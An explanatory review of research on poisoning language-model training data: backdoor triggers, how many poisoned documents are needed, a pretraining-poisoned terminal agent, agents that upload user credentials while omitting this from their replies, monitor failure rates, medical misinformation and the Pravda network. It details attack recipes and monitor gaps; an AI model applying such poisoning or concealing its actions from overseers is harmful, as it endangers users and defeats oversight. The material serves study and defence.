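Clean data can even strengthen a backdoor, as Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues found in *Homeopathic Learning* (2026). They told the model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user with a particular name. Earlier research had shown that a model trained on such lists can pick up traits of the model that wrote them, although the lists contain only numbers. A copy of Qwen3-8B fine-tuned on 5,000 of these lists never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users without the German instruction. After training on the mixture, the copy answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt contained the name and never otherwise.

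Clarke and colleagues suggest that the poisoned lists alone leave it unclear whether German goes with the number task or with the name. Clean lists show the same task without German, which leaves the name as the better explanation. In their simplified mathematical model, the strength of the backdoor, from 0 to 1, is

L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + q × m))

where p is the number of poisoned examples, m is the number of clean ones and q is how closely the two kinds resemble each other, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists linking German to the task and to the name. The researchers set them to 50 and 1,500 for illustration. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, L is 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to 0.76, while unrelated ones leave it at 0.03. The term c/p doesn't depend on clean data, so there is still a minimum amount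 of poison. With 100 poisoned examples, L can never exceed about 0.06.

A developer who tested a suspicious dataset by training on it alone could therefore miss a backdoor that appears once the data is mixed into a larger collection. The effect is less certain in pretraining, which Clarke and colleagues did not test. Their backdoor weakened again when batches contained fewer than one poisoned example on average. In the largest run by Souly and colleagues, which had one poisoned document per billion tokens, almost no batches would have contained one.

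Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, develop a more general theory using a very small classifier. They calculate how strong, and therefore how noticeable, a trigger must be when poison makes up a share π of one class of training examples. If the classifier's internal features are fixed, the required strength scales as π^(−1/2). If training can create a new feature that detects the trigger, the required strength scales as only π^(−1/4), so cutting the share a hundredfold requires a trigger about three times as strong, rather than ten times.

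They present this as a possible mechanism for the near-constant number of poisoned documents, but it only partly matches the experiment. The share of poison fell 22-fold between the standard 600-million and 13-billion-parameter runs. Under the second formula, the trigger would need to be about 2.2 times as strong to compensate, yet Souly and colleagues used the same trigger throughout. The theory also assumes unlimited training data, so it does not include the number of poisoned examples.

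### Are larger models easier to poison?

Larger models may need less poison because they learn more from each example. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, fine-tuned 24 open models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Each dataset contained 5,000 examples, of which 25 to 100 (0.5% to 2%) were poisoned. The poison taught models to do one of three things: answer harmful requests, express hostility towards a politician, or insert security flaws into code when the prompt gave a certain year, which is a backdoor.

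After five passes through the data, larger models had generally learned more of the harmful behaviour and the political bias than smaller ones. The trend for the code backdoor was in the same direction but was not statistically significant. In Google's Gemma 2, one of the eight model families, larger models appeared less susceptible. Bowen and colleagues suggest that this may result from distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's outputs, or that the smallest Gemma 2 was unusually easy to poison. Without that family, the trend was significant for all three kinds of poison.

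Because the datasets were all the same size, a 1% poison rate always meant 50 examples, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the number of poisoned examples from that of their share. It does suggest another explanation for the pretraining result. Larger models might learn the backdoor more readily while their additional clean data dilutes it, and the two effects might roughly cancel out. Souly and colleagues partly tested this by training the 600-million-parameter model on three amounts of data. The backdoor appeared after a similar number of poisoned documents in each case, so dilution seems to have little effect, at least over a fourfold range of dataset sizes.

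### More complicated behaviour and larger corpora

The experiment taught models to produce gibberish, which is a simple behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues that it does not prove that 250 documents could make a leading model steal data, which takes several steps. Anthropic also acknowledges that earlier researchers found it harder to plant backdoors that make a model write flawed code or bypass its safety training.

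*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) tested a more complicated backdoor in an agent, a model that can run commands on a computer. When the system date reached a chosen year, the agent carried out the user's request but also uploaded the user's credentials. The researchers fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model 161 times, varying the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately. They counted the backdoor as installed if it worked on at least 90% of triggered requests. It never reached that level with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when these made up almost half of the data, and it reached it regularly only with about 1,000 or more.

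This supports the idea that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the data, although the amount of clean data varied only fourfold, compared with a hundredfold in the Llama experiment. Near the threshold, the results depended heavily on chance. The attack's success rate ranged from 23% to 99.7% across four runs with the same data and almost identical training losses, so a developer watching the loss would not have noticed the difference.

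Clean examples also helped keep the backdoor hidden. Among models with a working backdoor, 31 of 36 misbehaved on no more than 2% of ordinary requests when clean examples were at least as numerous as poisoned ones, compared with 7 of 27 when poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones. An attacker who adds too many poisoned examples therefore risks exposing the backdoor to people who don't know the trigger.

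*Kerkoporta* (2026) reports a harder case, in which researchers trained coding agents to leak a configuration file. At poison rates of up to 10%, the attack sometimes worked on tasks like those in the training data but never on unfamiliar ones. Success on unfamiliar tasks required both higher rates and poisoned examples that included written reasoning about the trigger and the action. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, however, found some success at a poison rate of 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens of its pretraining corpus, which is close to the 420,000 in the gibberish experiment.

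Nobody has shown that the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant at the scale of today's largest models. The cleaned pretraining pool for Olmo 3 is about 35 times the size of the largest corpus in the gibberish experiment. In that pool, 250 documents of the same length would make up less than 0.000005% of the text. The experiments covered a 43-fold range of corpus sizes, so applying the result to Olmo 3 means extrapolating across a further range almost as wide.

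Souly and colleagues also put the documents into the corpus themselves, so none were lost to the moderation and filtering that a real attacker would face. Anthropic considers access to the corpus a greater obstacle than the number of documents, and says that an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make it longer. The researchers did not test whether one long page works as well as 250 separate documents. Their finding about crowded batches suggests that the long page might work less well if much of it ended up in the same batch.

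## A backdoor in a command-line agent that survives later training

The gibberish experiment measured its backdoor during pretraining, before any post-training. If post-training on clean data removed the backdoor, an attacker who can only post text on the web would gain little.

### Which planted behaviours lasted

In *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues deliberately planted backdoors in language models by fine-tuning them on poisoned examples. Clean safety training afterwards failed to remove the backdoors. Souly and colleagues note that supervised fine-tuning was the most effective of the safety methods in that work, especially on smaller models.

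Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, pointed out that the *Sleeper Agents* method requires a large amount of malicious data in a stage that outsiders can rarely reach. They instead poisoned 0.1% of the data in pretraining, the first stage of training, for models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters. They then fine-tuned the models on clean conversations and applied direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model.

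Three of the four planted behaviours survived later training. The most durable was a backdoor that made models produce gibberish, and in some models it still worked on every prompt containing the trigger. Another backdoor made a model repeat the text it had been given, which could expose a company's private instructions. In models with more than a billion parameters, this backdoor extracted more of that text than a hand-written attack on unpoisoned models did. The third behaviour needed no trigger and made models favour one product over another, or prefer false comparisons, such as California being larger than Texas.

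The fourth backdoor was meant to make a model answer harmful requests. After post-training, the poisoned models were no less safe than the clean ones, although the trigger often made them incoherent. Zhang and colleagues conclude that safety training overwrote the backdoor, but they also suggest that their briefly trained models may have been too weak to give coherent answers to such requests.

Safety training directly discourages harmful answers but contains little that would discourage gibberish after a strange string of characters. An experiment by Souly and colleagues supports this explanation. They took models with a backdoor that switched the answer to German and fine-tuned them on German questions answered in English. About 100 examples cut the attack success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%, and 2,000 brought it close to zero in Pythia. A developer could write such examples without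 knowing the trigger, but would have to know which behaviour to discourage.

### Stating a rule instead of showing it

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, published in October 2026, Xinyan Hu, Pingbang Hu and six colleagues tested whether poisoning an agent's pretraining data could affect what it does. Their agent turns plain-language requests into terminal commands. It learned from the poisoned data to issue a particular unwanted command whenever a trigger appeared.

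The researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, using the published Qwen3 design. Each model trained on the same 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1%, or about 100 million, were poisoned. All the post-training data was clean. Supervised fine-tuning used about 144,000 examples, nearly half of them about terminal commands. Preference tuning followed, with 9,369 pairs of answers, and then reinforcement learning on 200 terminal tasks, in which a program checked the agent's work.

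The researchers compared two kinds of poisoned document. Demonstrations were invented conversations in which the user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the unwanted command. An attacker would not know how the developer's software marks the start of each speaker's turn, so the researchers used 32 public formats and left out the one their own agent would use. Declarations were ordinary technical texts, such as forum answers and manual pages, that mentioned the rule as a fact. A language model wrote them on 10,000 topics in 50 styles, so that everything except the rule varied.

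They also compared two kinds of trigger. The rare trigger was a string of symbols that does not occur in normal text, so the attacker would have to place it where the agent will read it, for example on a web page. The ordinary trigger was any file path containing a certain company's name. People who work with that company's files would type it themselves, so the attacker would not need to do anything after the model's release.

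Declarations worked far better than demonstrations. After all the post-training, the 4-billion-parameter agent poisoned with declarations issued the unwanted command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of prompts with the ordinary trigger and 10.5% with the rare one. With demonstrations, the figures were 3.2% and 0.0%. File paths that were not in the poison worked as well as those that were, which suggests that the model had learned to respond to the company's name in a path, not just memorised examples.

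Hu and colleagues suggest that demonstrations teach a way of replying, which clean conversations can overwrite, while declarations teach a belief. Clean post-training shows the agent how to use a terminal but never contradicts that belief. They did not test this explanation directly, but other experiments have found that statements in training data can change behaviour:

- *Tell, don't show* (2023) reports that stated facts influenced how models generalised even when they conflicted with the examples in the data, and that this happened in models with only 330 million parameters.
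- In preliminary work, *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, by Nathan Hu, Benjamin Wright and colleagues, found that documents discussing a model's tendency to exploit flaws in its scoring could make this behaviour more or less common, although they contained no examples of it.
- Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, added documents about well-behaved AI systems to the pretraining data of 6.9-billion-parameter models. A measure of misaligned behaviour fell from 45% to 9%, and post-training weakened the effect without removing it.

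Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) found in *Believe It or Not* that fine-tuning a model on documents that assert a false fact often implants a genuine belief, but sometimes fails to.

For a developer, declarations are also harder to filter out than chat transcripts, because they read like any other page of technical advice.

### Attack success after each stage

The main results count a prompt as a success for the attacker if the agent issues the command at least once in 32 tries. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, then

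P(at least one success in 32 tries) = 1 − (1 − p)^32

If each try has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 32 tries is 1 − 0.99^32, or about 28%. The measure suits an attacker who can wait for many users to encounter the trigger, but it overstates the risk of any single request. The table shows the results for declarations, averaged over three training runs. The last column gives the success rate for single tries.

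| Trigger | Parameters | After pretraining | After fine-tuning | After preference tuning | After reinforcement learning | Single tries at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.6 billion | 8.0% | 14.2% | 15.4% | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| Ordinary | 1.7 billion | 2.9% | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| Ordinary | 4 billion | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| Rare | 0.6 billion | 0.4% | 3.1% | 3.9% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
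| Rare | 1.7 billion | 1.1% | 6.8% | 6.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| Rare | 4 billion | 0.4% | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Clean fine-tuning made the backdoor more visible. A freshly pretrained model has not learned the format in which the agent receives requests, so it rarely produces the command even if it has learned the rule. Once fine-tuning teaches the format, the rule starts to affect the model's answers. A developer who tested the model only before fine-tuning could therefore wrongly conclude that it was safe. *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (Kocyigit and Yildirim, 2026) reports a similar pattern for leaked test questions, whose effect on scores faded during further pretraining and returned after clean post-training.

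The rare trigger worked unevenly. If every try had the same independent chance of success, equal to the single-try rate of 1.8%, the 4-billion-parameter agent would have issued the command at least once on about 44% of prompts. It did so on 10.5%, so the successes must have clustered on certain prompts or in certain training runs.

The gap between the triggers may partly reflect the tasks paired with them. Prompts with the ordinary trigger asked the agent to set up software or machines, and the unwanted command resembles a normal step in that work. The researchers deliberately excluded download and installation requests from the rare trigger's tasks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the trigger.

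Success rose with model size for both triggers, even though every model trained on the same amount of poison. But the results varied greatly between runs that differed only in their random seeds. With the ordinary trigger, the 1.7-billion-parameter agents ended between 24.4% and 83.5%, and the 4-billion-parameter agents between 87.9% and 96.7%. With the rare trigger, the 1.7-billion-parameter agents ended between 0.3% and 9.4%, which overlapped with the ranges for both other sizes. The highest result for the smallest agents (3.6%) was close to the lowest for the largest (3.8%). Training length also complicates the comparison, because 100 billion tokens is about 167 tokens per parameter for the smallest model and 25 for the largest.

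### What ordinary tests showed

After post-training, the poisoned agents never issued the unwanted command on a standard set of 300 command-line requests, so a developer who tested them on ordinary requests would have seen nothing wrong. When the researchers removed the rare trigger from their own test prompts, or replaced it with a neutral identifier, the agents issued the command in at most 0.06% of tries. Models trained without poison never issued it, with or without a trigger. The researchers did not run a matching test on setup requests whose file paths contained a different company's name, so it is less clear how closely the ordinary backdoor depends on that name.

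Clean performance also barely changed. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on five general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the unpoisoned model. After reinforcement learning, the poisoned agents started their commands correctly 67.2% of the time and matched the reference command exactly 11.5% of the time, compared with 64.6% and 11.9% for the unpoisoned agent. A developer who suspected a backdoor would have to recover the trigger from the finished model or catch the command when the agent issued it.

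### Smaller amounts of poison

A poison rate of 0.1% amounted to roughly 500,000 short documents, far more than the 250 that caused gibberish output. To find out how few would be enough, Hu and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter model with fewer declarations about the rare trigger. When the trigger was present, the finished agent issued the command at least once on 0.8% of prompts with 50,000 documents and on 1.4% with 2,500 documents, or 0.0005% of the data. It did not issue the command on any prompts without the trigger.

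At 2,500 documents, roughly 22 of about 32,000 tries succeeded. The researchers trained only one model at each of these poisoning rates, and they attribute the higher success rate with less poison to chance. This random variation also makes it hard to tell whether the true success rate at 2,500 documents is closer to 0.1% or to several per cent.

They also trained models on corpora matched to each model's size. In all five runs with 250 poisoned documents, the finished agents never issued the command. These documents averaged only about 200 tokens, compared with nearly 1,700 in the gibberish experiment, so the agents saw much less poisoned text. But 2,500 documents, which contain slightly more text than the 250 gibberish ones, also had almost no effect. Training a model to issue a specific command after post-training seems to take far more poison than getting it to produce gibberish during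 pretraining.

One result from these runs is hard to explain. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 40 billion tokens with 50,000 poisoned documents reached 20.8% with the rare trigger. Models of that size trained on 100 billion tokens with about ten times as many poisoned documents averaged 4.0%, and none exceeded 9.4%. The longer training may have weakened the backdoor, or the 20.8% run may have been unusually favourable to the attacker.

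### Whether larger models keep more of the poison

The rise with model size seems to conflict with the company-preference experiment in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, where fine-tuning removed more of the planted opinion from larger models, but the two experiments differ in several ways.

The first difference is the behaviour. A question about which of two companies is better resembles many questions in ordinary chat data, and fine-tuning may teach a model to answer all of them more evenly. Larger models might learn this more thoroughly. But clean post-training data is unlikely to contain the agent's trigger, and none of it would teach the model not to respond to the trigger with the command.

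The experiments also measured different things. Graf and colleagues compared the probabilities a model gave to two prepared answers, while the agent experiment counted commands the model wrote. Counting an attack as successful if at least one of 32 tries works makes a weak backdoor look stronger, but this cannot explain the conflict, because the single-try rate with the ordinary trigger also rose with model size, from 0.7% to 50.9%. A more important difference is that Graf and colleagues could clearly detect an opinion before fine-tuning, so they could measure how much of it survived. The agent's backdoor barely showed at that stage, so nobody can calculate what share of it survived.

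The model sizes hardly overlap either. The opinion experiment used models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and the agent experiment used models with 0.6 billion to 4 billion. Zhang and colleagues planted preferences in models of up to 7 billion parameters and still found a consistent bias after post-training, with no clear relation to size. Graf and colleagues used a similar method and reused three of Zhang and colleagues' company pairs, so differences in triggers and scoring cannot explain all the disagreement. The post-training data also differed, and three pairs are a much smaller sample than Zhang and colleagues' 100 comparisons.

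The evidence therefore does not show that larger models generally keep more poison, or that they keep less. To settle the question, researchers would have to plant an opinion and a triggered command in the same models, give them the same post-training and count single answers for both. Hu and colleagues expect the largest commercial models to be at least as vulnerable as their own, but they are extrapolating from three small model sizes. Commercial developers also use far more post-training data, and many add a phase of training on high-quality text between pretraining and post-training. The effect of that phase on the backdoor is unknown.

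### Checking commands before they run

Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check an agent's actions than to rely on clean data. A filter would have to catch nearly every poisoned document, and declarations contain little that it could detect. Removing the trigger from users' requests would not work when the trigger is an ordinary file path that the agent needs for its task. Whatever the trigger is, the agent has to issue the harmful command before any harm occurs. Developers can run the agent in an isolated environment, give it only the permissions it needs, allow only listed commands, ask a person to confirm risky ones, or have another program screen each command.

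The check has to examine the command itself, because an agent's description of its work may leave the command out. The agents that Pallakonda and colleagues trained to upload credentials never mentioned the upload in their replies, because the replies in their training data had not mentioned it. A monitor that examined the agents' actions caught every malicious one and raised a false alarm on 1.73% of harmless ones.

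Other monitors have done worse. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors that made agents leak confidential user information in more than 80% of triggered tasks. Four guardrail models, separate models that screen for unsafe behaviour, failed to stop the leaks. Sending a customer's details to an outside service can be a normal part of an agent's job, so a monitor often needs context to recognise a leak.

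People are not very reliable either. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of the company's coding agent with 1,053 paid testers. In each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a request to run a plainly dangerous command. 13.6% of the testers refused it, while an automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused less often the longer a session lasted.

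That check receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot influence its decision. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that, in an earlier evaluation, the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had done something dangerous that the user had not authorised. None of these tests involved a backdoored model. To reduce delays, the check skips edits to files inside the user's project. It could therefore stop an unwanted command, but it would miss a backdoor that made an agent write subtly flawed code. Hu and colleagues did not test whether poisoned pretraining can plant behaviour of that kind, which would have to adapt to each project.

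## False claims without a trigger: medical misinformation and the Pravda network

A false answer to a medical question can do harm as soon as someone believes it, whereas a monitor can stop an agent's harmful command before it runs. Like a planted preference for one company over another, false medical text in the training data doesn't need a trigger and can affect anyone who asks about the subject.

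### Vaccine misinformation in The Pile

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this on The Pile, a public collection of text often used to train language models. They chose 60 topics, 20 each from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications, and found more than 14 million references to them in about 4.5% of the documents. They used GPT-3.5 to write 150,000 false articles in a day, then trained models on copies of The Pile in which some of these articles replaced genuine text. Clinicians rated the models' answers for harm without knowing which model had written them.

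TechSpot reports that in the first copies, false articles replaced 0.5% or 1% of the relevant text in one of the three fields. The resulting models produced more misinformation about the targeted topics and more harmful content about other medical subjects. The researchers then used vaccine misinformation to find the smallest amount of poisoned data that would still have an effect. With 0.01% of the training data poisoned, more than 10% of answers contained false information, according to *It's remarkably easy to inject new medical misinformation into LLMs*, an Ars Technica report reposted on the Kowatek blog. With 0.001% poisoned, more than 7% of answers were harmful.

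Those figures are shares of all answers, and even an unpoisoned model gives some bad ones. Tangermann, in *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI’s Training Data Is Misinformation*, quotes the researchers as reporting a 4.8% increase in harmful content at the lowest dose. That dose was one million of 100 billion tokens, or 2,000 articles, which cost $5 to generate. Carew, who summarised the study for other physicians, gives a p-value of 0.038. If the poison had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least that large about once in 26 experiments. This is fairly weak evidence on its own, though higher doses also increased harmful content. Carew also notes that the study used only one training dataset.

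The researchers estimated that a similar attack on Llama 2, a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles and cost less than $100. They multiplied the number of articles by 20 because the corpus is 20 times as large. Unlike with the gibberish backdoor, the share of false text probably matters here, because false text competes with accurate text about vaccines.

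In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) tested this competition between true and false text more directly by continuing to train Qwen2.5 models on statements about 52 simple facts, such as which animal runs fastest. When 10% of the statements were false, the models preferred the false answer in 5–9% of tests. At 50%, the figure was 27–33%, and at 90% or more it exceeded 55%. Because every run was the same length, runs with more false statements also had fewer true ones, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the number of false statements from the effect of their share.

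### Why the benchmarks missed it

Alber and colleagues' poisoned models scored about as well as unpoisoned ones on five medical benchmarks, probably partly because few benchmark questions concern the poisoned subject. As with a backdoor, the damage barely changes the average score. If 1% of the questions are about vaccines and poisoning lowers accuracy on them by 5 percentage points, the total score falls by 0.05 points. On a 1,000-question test where the model gets 60% right, chance moves the score by about 1.5 points. The test would need about a million questions for chance variation to be as small as the loss.

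This can't be the whole explanation, because the first poisoned models also wrote more harmful text about subjects the attack had not targeted. Another reason is that in medical benchmarks a model usually chooses from a few listed answers, whereas the clinicians read text the models had written. A model can choose the right option and still write something false. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, observed this after training models on false statements about capital cities. In three model families, some written answers gave the false capital even though the model had assigned a higher probability to the true one. They never saw a model write the true capital when it had assigned a higher probability to the false one.

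They also trained a 9-billion-parameter model on false statements about capitals and measured its score on MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark with 14,042 questions. It scored 4.4 points lower than the original model. A copy trained the same way on true statements scored only 0.3 points higher than the one trained on false statements, a difference within the range of chance. In a similar test with false statements about the spleen, the score fell by 8 points, only 0.2 points more than after training on true statements. A developer who noticed the drop would probably attribute it to the extra training, which did cause most of it.

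Asking a model directly about the poisoned fact is more informative, but the answer doesn't reliably predict how the model will use that fact. Tian and Rizoiu designed a game with eight cards, each naming a city. The model answers seven yes-or-no questions about whether a country's capital is among four of the cities, and a fixed rule then picks the card that best fits its answers. After training on 1,000 false statements per country, eight models preferred the false capital in 96–100% of direct tests. But the share of games that ended with the false card was only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points higher than after truthful training. More games also ended with a card that was neither the true capital nor the false one, apparently because the models' answers mixed the two facts.

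An audit that searches for one false detail can also miss other versions of the same claim. In January 2020, Facebook posts about the Australian bushfires claimed that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson in New South Wales. In fact, 183 people had faced legal action, and 24 of them were charged over fires allegedly lit on purpose. Tian and Rizoiu trained a model on the posts and asked it for summaries, opinions and briefings about the fires. Arson arrests appeared in 15 of its 36 answers, compared with 1 of 36 after training on neutral text and 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts. Only 7 of the 15 gave the number 183, so a search for that number would have missed the other 8 false accounts.

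They then varied the number and the wording separately. Texts with the correct number, 24, but the phrase "arrests for arson" still led to false claims of arrests in 58% of answers. Texts with the number 183 but accurate wording about charges led to no such claims. The experiment covered one story and one model, but it suggests that an auditor should read whole answers instead of searching for a known false figure.

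### Correcting the model or checking its answers

According to TechSpot, neither instruction tuning nor changing the prompt removed the effect of the medical poison. Training on the correct facts may not be enough either. In one of Tian and Rizoiu's experiments, false statements about capitals had replaced the true ones. After corrective training, the models preferred the right capital in at least 96% of direct tests but won only 10.8% of games, slightly below the 12.5% expected from picking cards at random. Unpoisoned models given the same corrective training won 88.4%. When the false statements had instead appeared alongside true ones, poisoned models won 82.7% of games after correction. Each comparison used only a few training runs, and the researchers don't yet know why the results differ so much.

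Alber and colleagues proposed checking a model's answers rather than changing the model. Their program picks out medical terms in an answer and compares the stated relationship between them with a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of established links such as which drug treats which disease. The check needs only the answer, so it works with any model. It also runs on ordinary consumer hardware, according to NYU Langone, the hospital system where members of the team work.

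The check caught 91.9% of harmful content, and its F1 score was 85.7%. F1 combines recall, the share of harmful content caught, with precision, the share of flagged content that really is harmful:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

These figures imply a precision of about 80%, so about one flag in five was a false alarm. If harmful claims are rarer in ordinary use than in the test, a larger share of flags will be false alarms. The check also requires the graph to contain the relevant fact, and it can't detect a missing warning because it examines only the relationships an answer states.

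Keeping the false text out of the corpus would be hard. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, a review of risks in health systems, calls it impractical and prohibitively expensive to have experts screen all the training data. At a minute each, one person working day and night would need almost 27 years to check the 14 million references to Alber and colleagues' 60 topics.

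### Medical studies from 2026

Several medical studies published in 2026 examined false information given to models during use. In *When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools*, Omar, Gorenshtien and colleagues (2026) gave 21 models 500 descriptions of hospital patients and had them choose, for each patient, between a genuine excerpt from a treatment guideline and a copy with one dangerous change. The models chose the altered copy 40.6% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. For some of the most serious changes, such as deleted allergy information and wrong doses, they chose it 54% to 62% of the time. Deleted text may be harder to notice than a false statement.

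Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* reports a larger test of nine models with more than a million prompts. The models often repeated false medical claims that appeared in realistic hospital notes or social-media posts. These experiments did not poison any training data, but they show that an unpoisoned model can repeat a false claim in its prompt. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* argues that for tools that retrieve documents, manipulated text at the point of use is often a more pressing risk than poisoned training data.

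*Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, published in January 2026, does address training. Drawing on earlier experiments, it argues that 100 to 500 poisoned samples are enough to plant a backdoor in a healthcare model, regardless of the dataset's size. In its main example, which is hypothetical, 250 altered images cause a hospital system to miss early lung cancers in certain groups of patients. The errors resemble known inequalities in care, so years pass before anyone suspects the data.

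### The Pravda network and two audits of chatbots

The Pravda network is a group of websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers in many languages. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), the network had about 150 sites and published 3.6 million articles in 2024. Few people seem to read them. The Decoder cites an estimate of fewer than 1,000 visitors a day for one of the sites. In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a non-profit that studies disinformation, concluded that the network was probably meant to influence AI systems more than human readers, a tactic it called "LLM grooming".

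The evidence that the Pravda network was built to influence AI models is circumstantial. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, quote John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist living in Moscow, who told Russian officials that pushing Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". This shows that people around the Russian government had the idea, but not that the network's owners acted on it. Mass-produced pages with few readers might also be an attempt to rank well in search engines.

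Sadeghi and Blachez of NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the false claim in about a third of their answers. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues found a much lower rate in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (*Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*, 2025). They argue that chatbots draw on such sites mostly when reliable sources have published little on a subject, a gap known as a data void.

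| | Sadeghi and Blachez | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Published 6 March 2025 | Tested 22 April 2025 |
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Subjects | 15 false stories spread by Pravda | 5 claims from NewsGuard, 5 obscure Pravda claims, 3 widely debunked claims |
| Questions | Full set not published | 13 yes-or-no questions with a request for sources, each asked 32 times |
| Repeated or supported the claim | 33.5% | 5% (21 of 416 answers) |
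| Other answers | 48.2% debunked it, 18.2% were inconclusive | 95% did not support it |

The choice of subjects explains only part of the difference. Each question in the second audit produced 32 answers, so the five questions on NewsGuard claims produced 160. Even if all 21 answers that supported a falsehood came from those five questions, the rate would be 13%, well below NewsGuard's 33.5%. The rest of the difference must come from NewsGuard's other stories, its additional chatbots, the wording of its questions or its scoring.

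Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for using obscure prompts designed to get around safety filters, and for counting some answers as repeating a claim when they had flagged it as false. The breakdown in the table, however, lists debunked answers separately. NewsGuard did not publish its prompts and coding scheme in full, so outsiders cannot check how it sorted individual answers.

The chatbots cited Pravda sites in 34 of the 416 answers, or 8%, and almost all of these came from Microsoft's Copilot. Only four of the 34 used a Pravda link to support a false claim. All 34 answered either NewsGuard's questions or those based on obscure Pravda stories, and none answered the three questions about well-known claims. Alyukov and colleagues see this pattern as evidence against grooming, which they would expect to affect many kinds of question.

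But someone who deliberately filled data voids would produce the same pattern. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it unlikely, because the network copies pro-Kremlin material indiscriminately instead of concentrating on neglected subjects. Lawfare argues that some false stories end up in search results by accident and others are planted there on purpose.

Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) showed in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* that a planted web page can make its way into chatbot answers. They set up 56 data voids, published one page for each, and questioned ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro. Their page appeared in the response in 31% of the combinations they tried, and in 42% when the website was easy enough for search engines to find. Only 26.8% of the answers that cited or used the page warned about it. An attacker who targets a neglected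 subject may therefore need only one well-placed page, whereas shifting what a model learns about vaccines took about 2,000.

### Telling learned claims from retrieved ones

Neither Pravda audit separated what the chatbots had learned in training from what they looked up online when answering. Sadeghi and Blachez wrote that the network was infiltrating chatbots' "retrieved data", but Meduza (2025) reported their findings under a headline about "training data". The distinction matters because blocking a website stops only the claims that a chatbot retrieves from it.

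The simplest way to test where a chatbot got a false claim is to ask the same question with web search on and off. If the claim appears only with search on, the chatbot probably found it online. If it also appears with search off, the model may have learned it in training, or it may have guessed, since models sometimes agree with a leading question about something nobody has published. A researcher can estimate how often this happens by asking about similar claims invented for the test, then compare that rate with the rate for the published claim.

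Dates can also help show whether a chatbot learned a claim in training or retrieved it through search. A model can't have learned a claim that first appeared after its training cutoff, the date of the latest material in its training data. NewsGuard's stories dated from April 2022 to February 2025, and it published its audit on 6 March 2025. A chatbot that repeated one of the newest stories almost certainly retrieved it, but it could have learned one from 2022. For older claims, researchers can compare versions of a model with cutoffs before and after the claim was published, with search off for both. A link in the answer doesn't prove that the chatbot retrieved the claim, because a chatbot can cite a page for something the model had already learned.

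These tests help explain a hoax from June 2026. Members of the Reddit group r/poisonai write absurd stories in the hope that AI systems will repeat them. One post claimed that US President Donald Trump had died on 7 June of rabies caught from Vice President JD Vance. By 25 June, AI summaries on the search engine DuckDuckGo were presenting the deaths as fact, as Dellinger (2026) reported in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI*.

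DuckDuckGo uses models from other companies, including Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku and Mistral Small 3, both released in 2025. Those models could not have learned about a death dated June 2026 in training, so they must have received the story from search results. The false summary had apparently disappeared by August, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). Its disappearance is also easier to explain if the problem lay in the search results. AdNews nevertheless says the model "absorbed" the story.

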